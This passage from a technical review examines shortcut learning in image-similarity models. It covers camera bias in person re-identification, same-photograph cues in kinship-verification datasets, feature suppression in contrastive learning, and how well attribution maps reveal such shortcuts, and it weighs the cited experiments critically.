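Suppose camera 1 gives person A the embedding (4, 5) and person B (2, 5), while camera 2 gives A (4, 1) and B (2, 1). The first number depends on the person and the second on the camera. The cosine similarity between A and B at camera 1 is 0.96, but between the two pictures of A it is only 0.80, so a search using camera 1's picture of A returns B. Subtracting each camera's mean embedding, (3, 5) for camera 1 and (3, 1) for camera 2, gives A (1, 0) and B (−1, 0) at both cameras, so the same search finds A.

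Subtracting each camera's mean embedding works only if changing the camera shifts everyone's embedding in about the same way. To check this, Song and colleagues compared how the embeddings of people seen by two cameras shifted from one camera to the other. In the embedding numbers whose means differed most between cameras, different people's shifts pointed in similar directions. Subtracting the camera means from only the 50 most camera-sensitive of TransReID-SSL's 384 numbers gave about half the improvement in mAP that came from subtracting them from all 384. Doing so for the 50 least sensitive gave almost none. Darkening the pictures also shifted different people's embeddings in similar directions, which suggests that brightness is part of the effect.

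The table gives mAP in percent before and after normalisation.

| Model | MSMT17 | Market-1501 | CUHK03 | PersonX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 29.8 → 32.2 | 22.5 → 30.0 | 8.4 → 13.5 | 24.7 → 36.8 |
| TransReID-SSL | 49.5 → 53.0 | 53.6 → 62.3 | 27.2 → 35.7 | 45.4 → 59.6 |
| TransReID | 67.8 → 66.7 | 43.1 → 52.5 | 29.9 → 34.5 | 57.7 → 65.8 |
| SOLIDER | 77.1 → 77.0 | 72.4 → 79.2 | 53.9 → 58.7 | 55.4 → 63.4 |

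All 12 models in the full test improved on every collection that was new to them. Of the 11 models trained on MSMT17, none gained more than 3.5 points there, and five lost up to 1.5 points. This is the clearest evidence that camera bias does more harm on cameras that were not in the training data, which matters because installed models usually run on such cameras.

SOLIDER gained 6.8 points on Market-1501 although its NMI with the cameras fell only from 7.3 to 6.9, so NMI does not capture everything that affects a ranking. The gain could come from rescaling the embeddings rather than from removing camera information, but an ablation on CUHK03 makes this unlikely, at least for TransReID-SSL. Normalising the whole collection with one mean and one standard deviation raised that model's mAP from 27.2% to only 28.8%, while using separate values for each camera raised it to 35.7%.

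Different cameras also capture people from different sides. On a subset of Market-1501, normalising by body angle (front, back or side) raised mAP from 68.3% to 75.0%, by camera to 76.2%, and by both to 80.5%. Among front views alone, camera normalisation still raised mAP from 84.1% to 91.1%, so body angle doesn't fully explain camera bias.

The method needs no retraining, but it requires knowing which camera took each picture. Using five pictures per camera made the results worse. Using more than 25 improved them, and the benefit levelled off above 100.

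A camera's mean also contains whatever its visitors have in common. If everyone at a staff entrance wears a uniform, subtracting that camera's mean removes the uniform from its embeddings but not from those of other cameras. Images of the same employee from the staff entrance and another camera might then match less well. Song and colleagues do not test this.

### When the model makes its own labels

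CC and TransReID-SSL have more camera bias on MSMT17 than the two models trained with identity labels. CC learns by repeatedly clustering its own embeddings and treating each cluster as one person, a guess called a pseudo-label. If a cluster holds several people photographed in front of the same wall, training pulls their embeddings closer together and strengthens the shortcut. Early in CC's training, about 80% of its clusters contained pictures from only one camera, and about 35% still did later.

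Song and colleagues separated camera bias from ordinary labelling errors using pictures of 500 people, with five pictures of each person from each of three cameras. They split some people's pictures into three clusters, either by camera or at random. When the labels were equally accurate, the models trained on the camera splits always did worse. Random splits with 91.9% accuracy gave a better model than camera splits with 93.8%. A developer who judged pseudo-labels only by their accuracy could therefore choose the worse set.

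The researchers tried two repairs on CC: clustering the normalised embeddings, and leaving out clusters that contain only one camera. These are the results on MSMT17, where perfect clusters would have an NMI of 19.2 with the cameras:

| Training | mAP | Recall@1 | NMI with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 29.8% | 57.1% | 32.5 |
| With normalised clustering | 44.6% | 71.9% | 26.5 |
| Without single-camera clusters | 45.4% | 73.7% | 25.4 |
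| With both repairs | 49.1% | 76.5% | 23.8 |

Part of the 19.3-point gain in mAP comes from extra information, because both repairs use camera labels and the original CC does not. PPLR-CAM, a method that already used camera labels, reached 40.7% in the researchers' own run and 44.4% with the repairs. The repaired CC scores higher than both, so the way it uses the labels matters too. On Market-1501, where CC already scored 82.6%, the repairs added only 2.6 points.

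Leaving out single-camera clusters removed 63.5% of the training pictures at the start but only about 3% by the end.

### Why wrong people from the same camera stay at the top

The usual test in person re-identification discards correct matches from the query's own camera, because they would make the task too easy, but keeps wrong matches from that camera. Suppose the query shows person A at camera 1. The model ranks another picture of A at camera 1 first, then B and C at camera 1, then A at camera 2. The test discards the first result, which leaves B and C above the remaining picture of A. Recall@1 for this query is therefore 0, and its average precision is 1/3.

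A model therefore gets no credit for matching a person through the camera's background, but it is still penalized for the mistakes this causes. This makes the test stricter than a random split of animal photographs, but also less like ordinary use, since an operator looking for a missing child would want every sighting, including those from the same camera.

Iodice and Mikolajczyk (2019), in *Person Re-identification with Bias-controlled Adversarial Training*, also removed the remaining wrong matches to see how much they matter. They did the same for wrong matches that shared the query's pose and, in a collection of cropped pictures, for those that showed the same part of the body.

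| Collection | Wrong matches removed | Recall@1 | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501 | Same camera | 87.0% → 88.6% | 72.9% → 75.3% |
| CUHK03 | Same pose | 60.7% → 63.5% | 72% → 74% |
| CropCUHK03 | Same body part | 39.6% → 60.5% | 52.6% → 69.8% |

On Market-1501, 13% of the queries failed, and removing the wrong people photographed by the same camera as the query fixed only about an eighth of these failures. In the rest, a wrong person from a different camera still ranked first. An eighth may overstate the camera's effect, because removing any wrong pictures from the gallery makes the search easier, and the researchers did not compare this with removing the same number at random. But they also trained the model on pictures from Market-1501's cameras, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that the effect would be larger with new cameras.

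Iodice and Mikolajczyk then tried to remove camera information from the embeddings by adding a penalty during training. With the ordinary embeddings, a simple classifier identified which of six cameras took an image 44% of the time. A moderate penalty cut this to 27% and left Recall@1 almost unchanged, at 87.2%. A stronger penalty cut it to 22%, but Recall@1 fell to 79.2%. Evidently, much of the camera information did little harm on this test, and removing more of it damaged features that identify people.

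### Background and clothing

Chasmai and Banerjee (2022), in *Person Re-Identification*, tested three models on a dataset from a course at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi. Painting over the background lowered mean average precision (mAP) from 98.5% to 69.8% for AlignedReID, from 95.1% to 75.2% for LA-Transformer and from 68.4% to 64.8% for Centroids-ReID.

They conclude that the models are somewhat overfitted to the background, but the evidence is weak. The reported Recall@1 values for these models are nearly all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably had only 28 queries. Masked pictures are also unfamiliar to a model that has seen only whole ones, and the masks sometimes cut off parts of the body. Adding masked pictures to AlignedReID's training gave an mAP of 76.7%, so unfamiliarity may explain a few of the 29 points it lost. A model that received only the black-and-white outline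 of each person reached 29.2%, so the outline contains some information about identity, as it does for whales.

Masking the background leaves the clothes visible. Iodice and Mikolajczyk list details of clothing among the features that should identify a person, which is reasonable for some tasks. A red coat is good evidence when the police are following someone through a station on one afternoon, but matching on it is a shortcut when they are looking for the same person a week later, because that person may be wearing something else and another person may be wearing a similar coat.

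People wear the same clothes throughout the tests above, so the tests cannot show whether a model recognises the person or the coat. Per-camera normalisation doesn't help either, because a coat that few others wear hardly affects the camera's mean. Song and colleagues mention changes of appearance as a separate research problem and do not test them. A suitable gallery would contain the queried person in different clothes and other people in clothes like those in the query. If the other people ranked higher, the model would be matching by clothes. SOLIDER's mAP of 79.2% on Market-1501 is therefore not evidence that it could find someone who has changed clothes.

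### Families cropped from one photograph

A tight crop around the face removes most of the clothing and background, but not every shortcut. Kinship verification, the task of deciding from two face pictures whether the people are related, shows this unusually clearly.

Two of its standard collections, KinFaceW-I and KinFaceW-II, appeared in 2014 and contain both parent-child pairs and unrelated pairs. In 2016, Bordallo Lopez, Boutellaa and Hadid pointed out in *Comments on the "Kinship Face in the Wild" Data Sets* that the two faces in most related pairs had been cropped from the same photograph. The faces in an unrelated pair normally come from two photographs, because they belong to different families.

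They showed how easy this made the task by testing a method that needs no training. It averages the chrominance of each picture, which is its colour without its brightness, and measures the distance between the two averages. If the averages are (12, 18) and (13, 17), the distance is 1.4 and the method would call the pair related. If the second average is (4, 25), the distance is 10.6 and it would not. The method performed about as well as the best kinship systems of the time. The researchers recommended that others stop using the collections unless they had a compelling reason that took the problem into account.

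Colour alone is not conclusive, because parents and children also tend to have similar skin. Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *From Same Photo*, therefore used people who were probably unrelated to train a network to detect whether two faces came from the same photograph. They collected 24,827 photographs from the web of groups such as school classes, business meetings and sports teams, which gave 914,517 possible pairs of faces. For the negative examples, they replaced one face in each pair with a face from another photograph. On new pairs, the network's error rate was about 7% at the threshold where false matches and missed matches were equally common.

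They then applied it to five kinship collections. They fitted only the threshold to the kinship labels, although they also chose the crop size that worked best on each collection. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of published kinship systems. Guessing gives about 50%.

| Collection | Same-photo network | Median of published systems | Best published system |
|---|---|---|---|
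| KinFaceW-I | 76.8 | 78.8 | 96.9 |
| KinFaceW-II | 90.2 | 82.8 | 97.1 |
| Cornell KinFace | 76.7 | 79.0 | 94.4 |
| TSKinFace | 88.6 | 87.2 | 93.4 |
| Families in the Wild (FIW) | 58.6 | 68.8 | 74.9 |

Dawson and colleagues write that their network does as well as or better than most published systems, but in their own table it beats the median on only two of the five collections. That is still remarkable for a network that never trained on kinship, and it means that a high score on KinFaceW-II or TSKinFace is weak evidence that a system can recognise a family resemblance. The result does not prove that the published systems used the shortcut, because the researchers did not examine them.

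One can estimate how many related pairs would have to share a photograph to produce these figures. Let q be the share that do, h the network's rate of detecting such pairs and e its rate of false alarms on all others. With equal numbers of related and unrelated pairs,

accuracy = ½ + ½ q (h − e)

Since h − e is at most 1, q must be at least 2 × accuracy − 1. So q is at least 80% for KinFaceW-II and at least 54% for KinFaceW-I.

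The second number is puzzling because *Facial Kinship Verification*, a review by Wu, Feng and colleagues (2022), describes the pairs in KinFaceW-I as coming from different photographs. That description may be wrong, since Bordallo Lopez and colleagues criticised both collections and Dawson and colleagues found pairs in KinFaceW-I that appear to share a photograph. The network may also have learned to detect similarities other than a shared photograph. People in one school or team photograph often share an ancestry, and their faces were all photographed in the same period. Detecting shared ancestry or period would help the network separate real families from random pairs, even if every face came from its own photograph.

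The comparison with people is also uncertain. Dawson and colleagues report that the network beats human judges on the four collections for which they list human results. They list human accuracy on KinFaceW-I as 71.0%, but the human results that Wu and colleagues list for that collection average about 79%. Human judges can use shortcuts too, because many of the pictures show celebrities whose relatives are well known. In a test on FIW where participants were told to skip anyone they knew, average accuracy was only 57.5%.

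### What changed afterwards

Dawson and colleagues recommended running a same-photo detector on every new kinship collection. Its makers could then remove pairs taken from the same photograph, or include equal numbers of them among the related and unrelated pairs so that sharing a photograph no longer suggests kinship. They also warned about carelessly chosen unrelated pairs, such as a child who looks older than the supposed parent, because a system could reject these without checking whether the faces look alike.

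According to Wu and colleagues, the main competitions used KinFaceW in 2014 and 2015 and FIW from 2017. FIW is much larger and has several pictures of each person from different periods. The *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (2020) notes that FIW's designers considered the same-photo problem from the start. It attributes the same-photo network's low score on FIW, 58.6%, to insufficient training. A simpler explanation is that FIW contains fewer pairs from the same photograph, as its designers intended. The score is still above chance, so some of the same-photo clue may remain.

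Some researchers kept using the old collections. Dawson and colleagues' table of published results includes 14 papers that reported accuracy on KinFaceW in 2017 and 2018, after the advice to stop using it.

### What this means for face verification

Face verification means deciding whether two pictures show the same person, so a parent and child who match in a kinship test should not match here. The same-photo network is relevant because Dawson and colleagues built it on VGG-M-Face, a network trained to recognise faces, without changing its weights. The features of VGG-M-Face must therefore contain enough information about light, blur, colour or background to tell whether two faces came from the same photograph. A face verification score that uses such features could rise when two different people are photographed in the same light, and fall when one person is photographed in different light.

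Whether it does so, and by how much, is a separate question, as the camera experiments on Market-1501 showed. A test would change the lighting, hair, beard or sharpness of one picture while keeping the face the same, and measure how much the score changes and how often it crosses the match threshold. None of the studies discussed here included such a test. The attributions for VGG-16 described earlier, which fell on the eyes or nose, don't answer the question either, because that network was trained to classify everyday objects.

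The experiments on people in this section used research models on research collections, not the cameras and face databases that police forces, shops or airports run. They give good reason to expect camera bias when a person re-identification model moves to new cameras, but they do not show how many false matches this bias causes in any deployed system.

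## Why do models learn to match on shortcuts?

Similarity models learn to give similar embeddings to the two inputs in a positive pair and dissimilar embeddings to the two inputs in a negative pair. A positive pair may be two photographs of the same product, two crops of one photograph, or a photograph and its caption. Training does not specify which features should distinguish positive pairs from negative ones, so a model can use any feature that positive pairs share and negative pairs do not.

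### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning turns this into a multiple-choice question. The model receives an image, one positive and many negatives, and has to pick out the positive. The standard loss for this task is InfoNCE, which Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, write as

loss = −log [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + Σᵢ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ]

Here s is the cosine between the image and its positive, and sᵢ is its cosine with negative i. The temperature τ sets how much a difference in cosine matters. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the positive.

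Suppose τ is 0.1, there are 255 negatives, and the model uses only the background. The positive shares the image's background and has a cosine of 0.9 with it, while the negatives have other backgrounds and cosines of 0.1. The positive's term is e⁹, or about 8,103, and the negatives' terms add up to 255 × e¹, or about 693. The probability is 8,103 / 8,796 = 0.92 and the loss is 0.08, compared with 5.55 for guessing. Since the loss can't go below zero, learning to recognise the object could lower it by at most 0.08, so training puts little pressure on the model to learn the object.

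If five of the negatives share the background, their cosines are also 0.9 and the loss rises to 1.8. Learning enough about the object to lower those five cosines to 0.5 would reduce the loss to 0.16. Training therefore pushes the model strongly to learn the object in this batch, but hardly at all in the first.

### What positive pairs have in common

Collections often contain batches like the first one because the positives for each item come from a single source. An eBay seller photographs a lamp several times on the same carpet, a camera trap takes a burst of one lynx, and a family's faces come from one photograph. Randomly chosen negatives mostly come from other sources. This fits Kobs and Hotho's finding that the image collection mattered more than the loss function. Replacing or removing backgrounds during training works because backgrounds then no longer separate positives from negatives.

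Methods that learn from pictures alone make their own positives. SimCLR takes two random crops of one picture and randomly changes their colours and sharpness. The model can identify the positive only by what these changes leave intact in both crops. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, note that without the colour changes, the crops' shared colours hinder the model from learning the object's class, and the embeddings get much worse. Both crops usually include some of the same background, so cropping doesn't discourage the model from matching on it.

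Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that cropping also explains why SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched fish photographs by the people in them. A person in the middle of a picture appears in most crops, so recognising the person is enough to pair two crops of the same picture. This is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the models with different crops.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) retrained models with different image alterations, though they used class labels instead of pairs of crops. Adding blur made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to compression and other processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to camera traces. Combining blur with colour changes and conversion to greyscale greatly reduced its sensitivity to both. But random colour changes also discourage a model from using colour when it matters, as in identifying a bird by its plumage.

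For CLIP, the positive is a caption. If captions often repeat the writing in a picture, the model can easily find the right one by reading that writing. Kauffmann and colleagues give this explanation for why CLIP matched logos, and a similar one for its response to faces. Captions seldom describe details such as the spots on a particular jaguar, so learning from captions does little to make a model encode them.

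### Easy features suppress harder ones

The worked example assumes that a model which has found one sufficient feature will neglect the others. Researchers call this feature suppression, and Chen and colleagues tested it by making pictures in which two features could each identify the positive. In one design, each picture contained two handwritten digits. One was always 20 pixels wide, while the other ranged from 20 to 80 pixels. After training, the researchers measured how well a linear classifier could recognise the small digit from the embeddings:

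| Width of the other digit | Trained with labels | SimCLR, τ = 0.05 | SimCLR, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 99.1% | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| 50 pixels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 87.5% |
| 60 pixels | 99.1% | 88.5% | 24.9% |
| 80 pixels | 99.0% | 39.9% | 20.3% |

An untrained network reaches about 17% accuracy, so at the higher temperature SimCLR learned almost nothing about the small digit when the other digit was large. It still recognised the large digit more than 97% of the time.

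In another design, the researchers gave each picture a random number, stored in extra channels and identical in both crops. Fewer than 15 bits were enough to make a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ignore the visible picture completely. So few bits suffice because few negatives share the positive's number. With 255 negatives, an average of one shares an 8-bit number, and in more than 99% of batches none shares a 15-bit number. Larger batches help little, because the batch size must double to offset each extra bit. The random numbers did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a model that learns by reconstructing its input.

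*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) reports a similar result with a more familiar shortcut. When each CIFAR-10 picture had its own watermark in the corner, SimCLR's loss quickly dropped to zero. Real backgrounds are rarely unique to one picture, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their pictures are not fully realistic. These experiments show that suppression can be complete, but they don't measure how strong it is in ordinary photographs.

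Longer training may not recover the missing feature. Robinson and colleagues prove that, for any feature, a network that captures it and a network that discards it can both reach the lowest possible loss. The proof assumes independent, evenly distributed features and an unlimited number of negatives. It implies that something besides the loss, such as the network's architecture or the way training adjusts it, must favour the easier feature. When Robinson and colleagues trained 33 networks on pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture, a lower loss was associated with better recognition of colour but worse recognition of shape and texture.

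The temperature affects which features the model learns. In the batch with five negatives that share the background, those five account for 98% of the total push from the negatives when τ is 0.1, but only 9% when τ is 0.5. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that the model can't rule out by background. Robinson and colleagues found that low temperatures improved how well models represented shape and texture but worsened how well they represented colour, and high temperatures did the reverse. They also prove that if the positive and all the negatives share a feature, training discards that feature. For example, using only negatives from the same street would help a model to recognise bicycles but make it worse at recognising streets.

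*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026), which studies the diagnosis of a type of leukaemia, defines suppression as occurring when an embedding misses one or more features on a list of targets. This definition seems useful for image search, where leaving the street out of the embedding is a fault only if the user wants to find the street.

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2024), Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues tested whether shortcuts suppress other features in models that match pictures with captions. They gave each picture a unique number, which they drew across the top of the picture and added to the end of its captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained VSE++, a smaller model, from scratch. With the numbers present at test time, both models matched pictures and captions perfectly. Without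 them, VSE++ failed almost completely and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning.

The numbers were not harmful in themselves. When they appeared only in the pictures or only in the captions, where they could not help with matching, CLIP's results did not fall and VSE++'s fell only slightly. CLIP's results also did not fall when every pair had the same number.

Bleeker and colleagues also present a theorem that contrastive learning never captures everything that several captions say about a picture, but their experiment is better evidence. The theorem relies on the assumption that training discards whatever the current caption doesn't need. For example, if one caption mentions that a car is red and another that it is on a street, the model would discard the street when learning from the first. They acknowledge that the loss doesn't require this, so "never" is too strong.

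### Training changes that target suppression

Robinson and colleagues propose implicit feature modification (IFM), which makes the multiple-choice question harder for whatever features the model is using. It lowers the positive's cosine by a small amount ε, raises every negative's by the same amount, and averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. With ε = 0.1, the cosines in the first batch of the worked example become 0.8 and 0.2, and the modified loss is 0.49 instead of 0.08. Learning the object can then reduce the loss by more.

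On the pictures that varied in colour, shape and texture, IFM improved recognition of all three features at every temperature tested. On photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, it raised accuracy only from 80.4% to 81.1%.

Bleeker and colleagues tried IFM on their numbered pictures, along with latent target decoding (LTD). LTD adds a second task, in which the model must use its embedding of a caption to reproduce the embedding that a separate language model gives the same caption. An embedding that contained only the number would do badly at this. The table shows how often the top-ranked caption was correct for a picture when the test pairs had no numbers. (The researchers ran the baselines separately for the two methods, and the results differed by less than a point.)

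| Model and collection | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and LTD | With numbers and IFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 86.9% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 63.8% | 13.6% | 18.9% | 23.4% |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 52.6% | 0.1% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 42.2% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

IFM helps CLIP more than LTD does, but it doesn't help VSE++, probably because CLIP had useful features before the numbers appeared, while VSE++ had to learn them from scratch. Neither method restores the accuracy of ordinary training. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports that reconstruction losses require too much computation for training at CLIP's scale.

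Another approach is to choose harder negatives. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that takes an image's negatives from its own cluster of similar images. If a model clusters by background, the negatives will share the background, as five of them did in the second batch. Robinson and colleagues' results suggest that making the negatives too hard would suppress features useful for other searches.

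A model can also be repaired after training. Stojnić and colleagues add a linear layer that changes the embeddings so that a classifier can no longer identify the JPEG settings, while keeping them close to the originals. This made CLIP, SigLIP and several other models less sensitive to compression, and also to resizing and camera traces, which the layer did not target. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same or rose slightly. Many models improved on unusual test sets, such as sketches, but DINOv2, which was less sensitive to begin with, sometimes got worse.

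This is more encouraging than the jaguar experiment, in which penalizing one shortcut strengthened another. The difference may be that compression, resizing and camera traces are all fine pixel-level signals. But removing these signals makes models worse at some tasks. Stojnić and colleagues found that models trained to be more sensitive to compression were better at detecting AI-generated pictures.

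### Data or learning method?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that Clever Hans effects in models trained without labels come less from the data than from the learning method. They point out that CLIP matched the garbage trucks by their logo and the other models did not. But CLIP learned from internet pictures with captions, so it differed from the other models in its data as well as its method. Their explanation for CLIP also depends on the data, since learning to read text in pictures helps CLIP match captions only if the captions repeat that text.

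Chen and colleagues provide better evidence for the claim. They placed copies of a handwritten digit over each ImageNet photograph and trained models on the results. As the number of different digits grew, SimCLR's embeddings became much worse for recognising objects, while a model trained with ImageNet labels on the same pictures was hardly affected. The digit helped SimCLR match two crops of a picture only because both crops contained it.

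Stojnić and colleagues take the opposite view of traces left by processing and cameras, arguing that models learn them because of correlations in the training data. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varied the share of its pictures that received that setting from 0% to 100%, giving the rest a random setting. At 0%, a classifier could barely identify the compression from the trained network's embeddings. As the share rose, the compression became easier to identify and interfered more with recognising the class.

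In a layer-by-layer comparison, all the networks picked up compression in the early layers. The network trained on ordinary ImageNet lost some of this information in the later layers, but one trained on a strong correlation kept it.

A second experiment used captioned pictures from LAION, a web collection in which subject and camera settings are linked. Football pictures, for example, tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. The researchers drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures, with a weak, natural or strong link, and trained models on each set with CLIP's loss. The camera consistently interfered more with models trained on the strong set. It tended to interfere less with those trained on the weak set, though the amount of camera information in the embeddings showed no clear pattern.

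These experiments are strong evidence that correlations in the data can cause a shortcut, because the learning method stayed the same. The method can also matter. Stojnić and colleagues greatly reduced the sensitivity by altering colours and sharpness during training, without changing the picture collection. They also accept that models such as DINOv2 can use camera traces to match two views of one picture, even though these models don't learn from labels or captions.

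The two groups are partly explaining different shortcuts. When a model learns from labels or captions, a feature is useful only if it correlates with them, so the data largely determine which shortcuts are available. When a model learns from two crops of a picture, any feature that appears in both crops is useful, even if it is unrelated to the subject. Kauffmann and colleagues' claim is therefore plausible for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, but their evidence for CLIP is weak.

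Researchers could test whether the data or the method is the main reason SimCLR matches fish photographs by the people in them. They could train SimCLR and a label-based model on two sets of fish photographs, one in which people appear mostly with certain kinds of fish and one in which people are equally common with every kind. If SimCLR still matched people after training on the second set, while the label-based model matched fish after training on either, the method would be the main cause. If both models relied on people after training on the first set but not the second, the data would be the main cause. For CLIP, researchers could delete from each caption any words visible in its picture and retrain the model. If CLIP still matched trucks by their logos, the overlap between captions and the writing in pictures would not be the explanation.

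## How far can an attribution be trusted to reveal a shortcut?

Suppose an online market lists 1,000 products, 20 from each of 50 sellers, and nearly every photograph has a small tag in one corner with the seller's name. A user searches with a picture of a brass lamp tagged "Oak & Co". The top result is a glass lamp with the same tag and a similarity score of 0.80. An older, untagged photograph of the brass lamp comes second with 0.74. A BiLRP map assigns 0.50 of the 0.80 to the pair of tags.

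Saying that the map reveals a shortcut could mean three different things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the tag is a clue to the product in this collection, that the model can match pictures by their tags, or that the model matched these two pictures by their tags.

The tag is a clue to the product because it identifies the seller, which narrows 1,000 products to 20. This is true whichever model is used, and anyone can find it out by counting tags. An attribution map can't reveal this, because it covers only one pair of pictures and doesn't show which tags go with which products.

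A shortcut-only test, which hides everything except the tag, can show whether the model can match by tags. The Shortcut Signal Indicator for animal pictures relies on such tests. A random ranking would put the right product first for about 0.1% of queries, while perfect matching by tags would do so for about 5%. If the model reaches 4%, it can match by tags, and the tags must hold some information about the product, because otherwise the result would stay at chance. But the test hides the lamps, so it doesn't show what the model uses when they are visible.

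The best evidence about this match comes from erasing the tag from both full pictures. Erasing it from only one would create a new difference between them. If the glass lamp's score falls to 0.60 and the older picture of the brass lamp stays near 0.74, the tag decided the ranking. If the glass lamp's score falls only to 0.79, the match did not need the tag, whatever the map shows. The tag alone might still have been enough for a match, which one could check by keeping the tags and replacing the lamps. Erasing a patch of plain wall the same size as the tag would show how much of any fall in score comes from the editing itself.

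An attribution also applies to this particular match and doesn't require changing the pictures. If it divides the score correctly, most of the 0.80 comes from the tags. Several experiments have tested whether attributions are that reliable, but most used classifiers, so their results may not fully apply to similarity scores.

### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can check an explanation if they know what the model relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues therefore planted shortcuts in the hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs they used to train classifiers. In the hand X-rays, for example, they added a hospital's tag to the images of children before puberty. For other models, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background as the shortcut.

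In one study of explanations, researchers used edits, rather than the explanations themselves, to confirm whether a model relied on a shortcut. They added a tag, stripes or blur to pictures that the model had assigned to other classes, and measured how often it switched to the class associated with that signal. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every signal.

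They then tested four heat-map methods, using a measure of how alike two maps look. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for integrated gradients, the first-order counterpart of integrated Jacobians:

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a tagged picture, and an ideal map of the tag alone | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
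| Normal model on a tagged picture, and the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Shortcut model and normal model, both on an untagged picture | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

The maps usually highlight the tag when the model relies on it, which helps someone who already suspects the tag, but they also highlight it when the model ignores it. On the dog pictures, the two models' values are almost the same, so a highlighted tag is almost no evidence that the model relies on it. With plain gradients, the value is higher for the model that ignores the tag (0.76) than for the one that relies on it (0.71).

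The last row represents a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this user. The low values don't fit that conclusion well, because they mean the two models' maps look quite different. However, a user normally has only one model, and an unusual map of an untagged picture wouldn't point to a tag that isn't there. With the blurred background, all the methods performed poorly even when the blur was present and the researchers knew about it.

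Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that these similarity values are hard to interpret. In their toy example, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure in the first row, where a perfect map scores 1. They propose instead training a classifier to tell from a heat map whether it came from a model with a planted shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 models with it and 100 without it on pictures of simple shapes.

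A classifier was trained to detect a shortcut from the heat maps of 140 models, each labelled as having that shortcut or not. It was right 72% to 83% of the time on one collection of shapes and 99% to 100% on another, where guessing would give 50%. On the second collection, it was right at least 98% of the time even when the picture lacked the planted signal and belonged to an unrelated class, although people could see nothing suspicious in those maps. Heat maps can thus contain information about a shortcut that users can't see. But someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no labelled models to train a classifier on, so the experiment doesn't fully support the paper's title, which says that some explanations may work for unknown shortcuts.

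### Watermarks that predict nothing

An attribution map might highlight a watermark because the model learned to use it, or because the watermark is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tried to tell these explanations apart using 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. They added a translucent logo with text to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, to half of each in a second, and to none in a third.

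The models trained on the first set learned the shortcut. Accuracy here is the probability that a model rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. For the models trained on the first set, accuracy fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark no longer went with dogs. Models trained on the balanced set stayed at about 89% in every test.

They then applied five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, and divided the average importance inside the watermark area by the average over the whole picture. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, however the model had been trained. The presence of a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio (R²). Whether the watermark had been predictive or balanced during training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the model, also highlighted the watermark.

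The maps assigned watermarks the most importance in models trained without them. This is partly justified, because the watermark lowered these models' accuracy from 90% on clean pictures to 87% on the balanced test set and 85% on the set where most dogs had the watermark. The balanced models are better evidence against the maps, because the maps still highlighted the watermark when it hardly affected accuracy.

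A model may use the pixels that an attribution highlights without using them as evidence for its answer. Suppose a watermark adds 3 to the brightness of a dog's ear. To recover the ear's own brightness, the model has to detect the watermark and subtract 3, so the attribution may highlight the watermark even though the model doesn't use it as evidence of a dog. A user who mistook this correction for a shortcut and removed it would make the model worse.

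Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low. The pictures contained the same information, and retrained models were about as accurate. But one version of LRP now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present, while the other still gave it more. This is a serious problem for anyone who reads an LRP map as a description of what the model learned. It resembles the problem of black pixels receiving no relevance.

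The study tested one type of classifier, used the attribution methods' default settings, and took the absolute value of every score before averaging. If one watermark pixel contributes +5 and another −5, their total effect is zero, but their absolute values add up to 10. BiLRP, which the study did not test, keeps the signs, so adding up its scores for the two tags could cancel contributions that would look strong in a map of absolute values.

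### What a highlighted tag means in a similarity map

For the two lamps, the watermark study gives a strong reason not to infer from the map that the tag is a clue to the product. It also weakens the claim that the score rests on the tag, because printed text has sharp edges and strong contrast, which may themselves raise the tag's relevance. BiLRP could amplify this effect because it multiplies relevance from the two pictures. If contrast doubled the relevance of each tag, the score for the pair of tags could be four times as high, though not necessarily, since products with opposite signs can cancel when BiLRP adds them up over the embedding.

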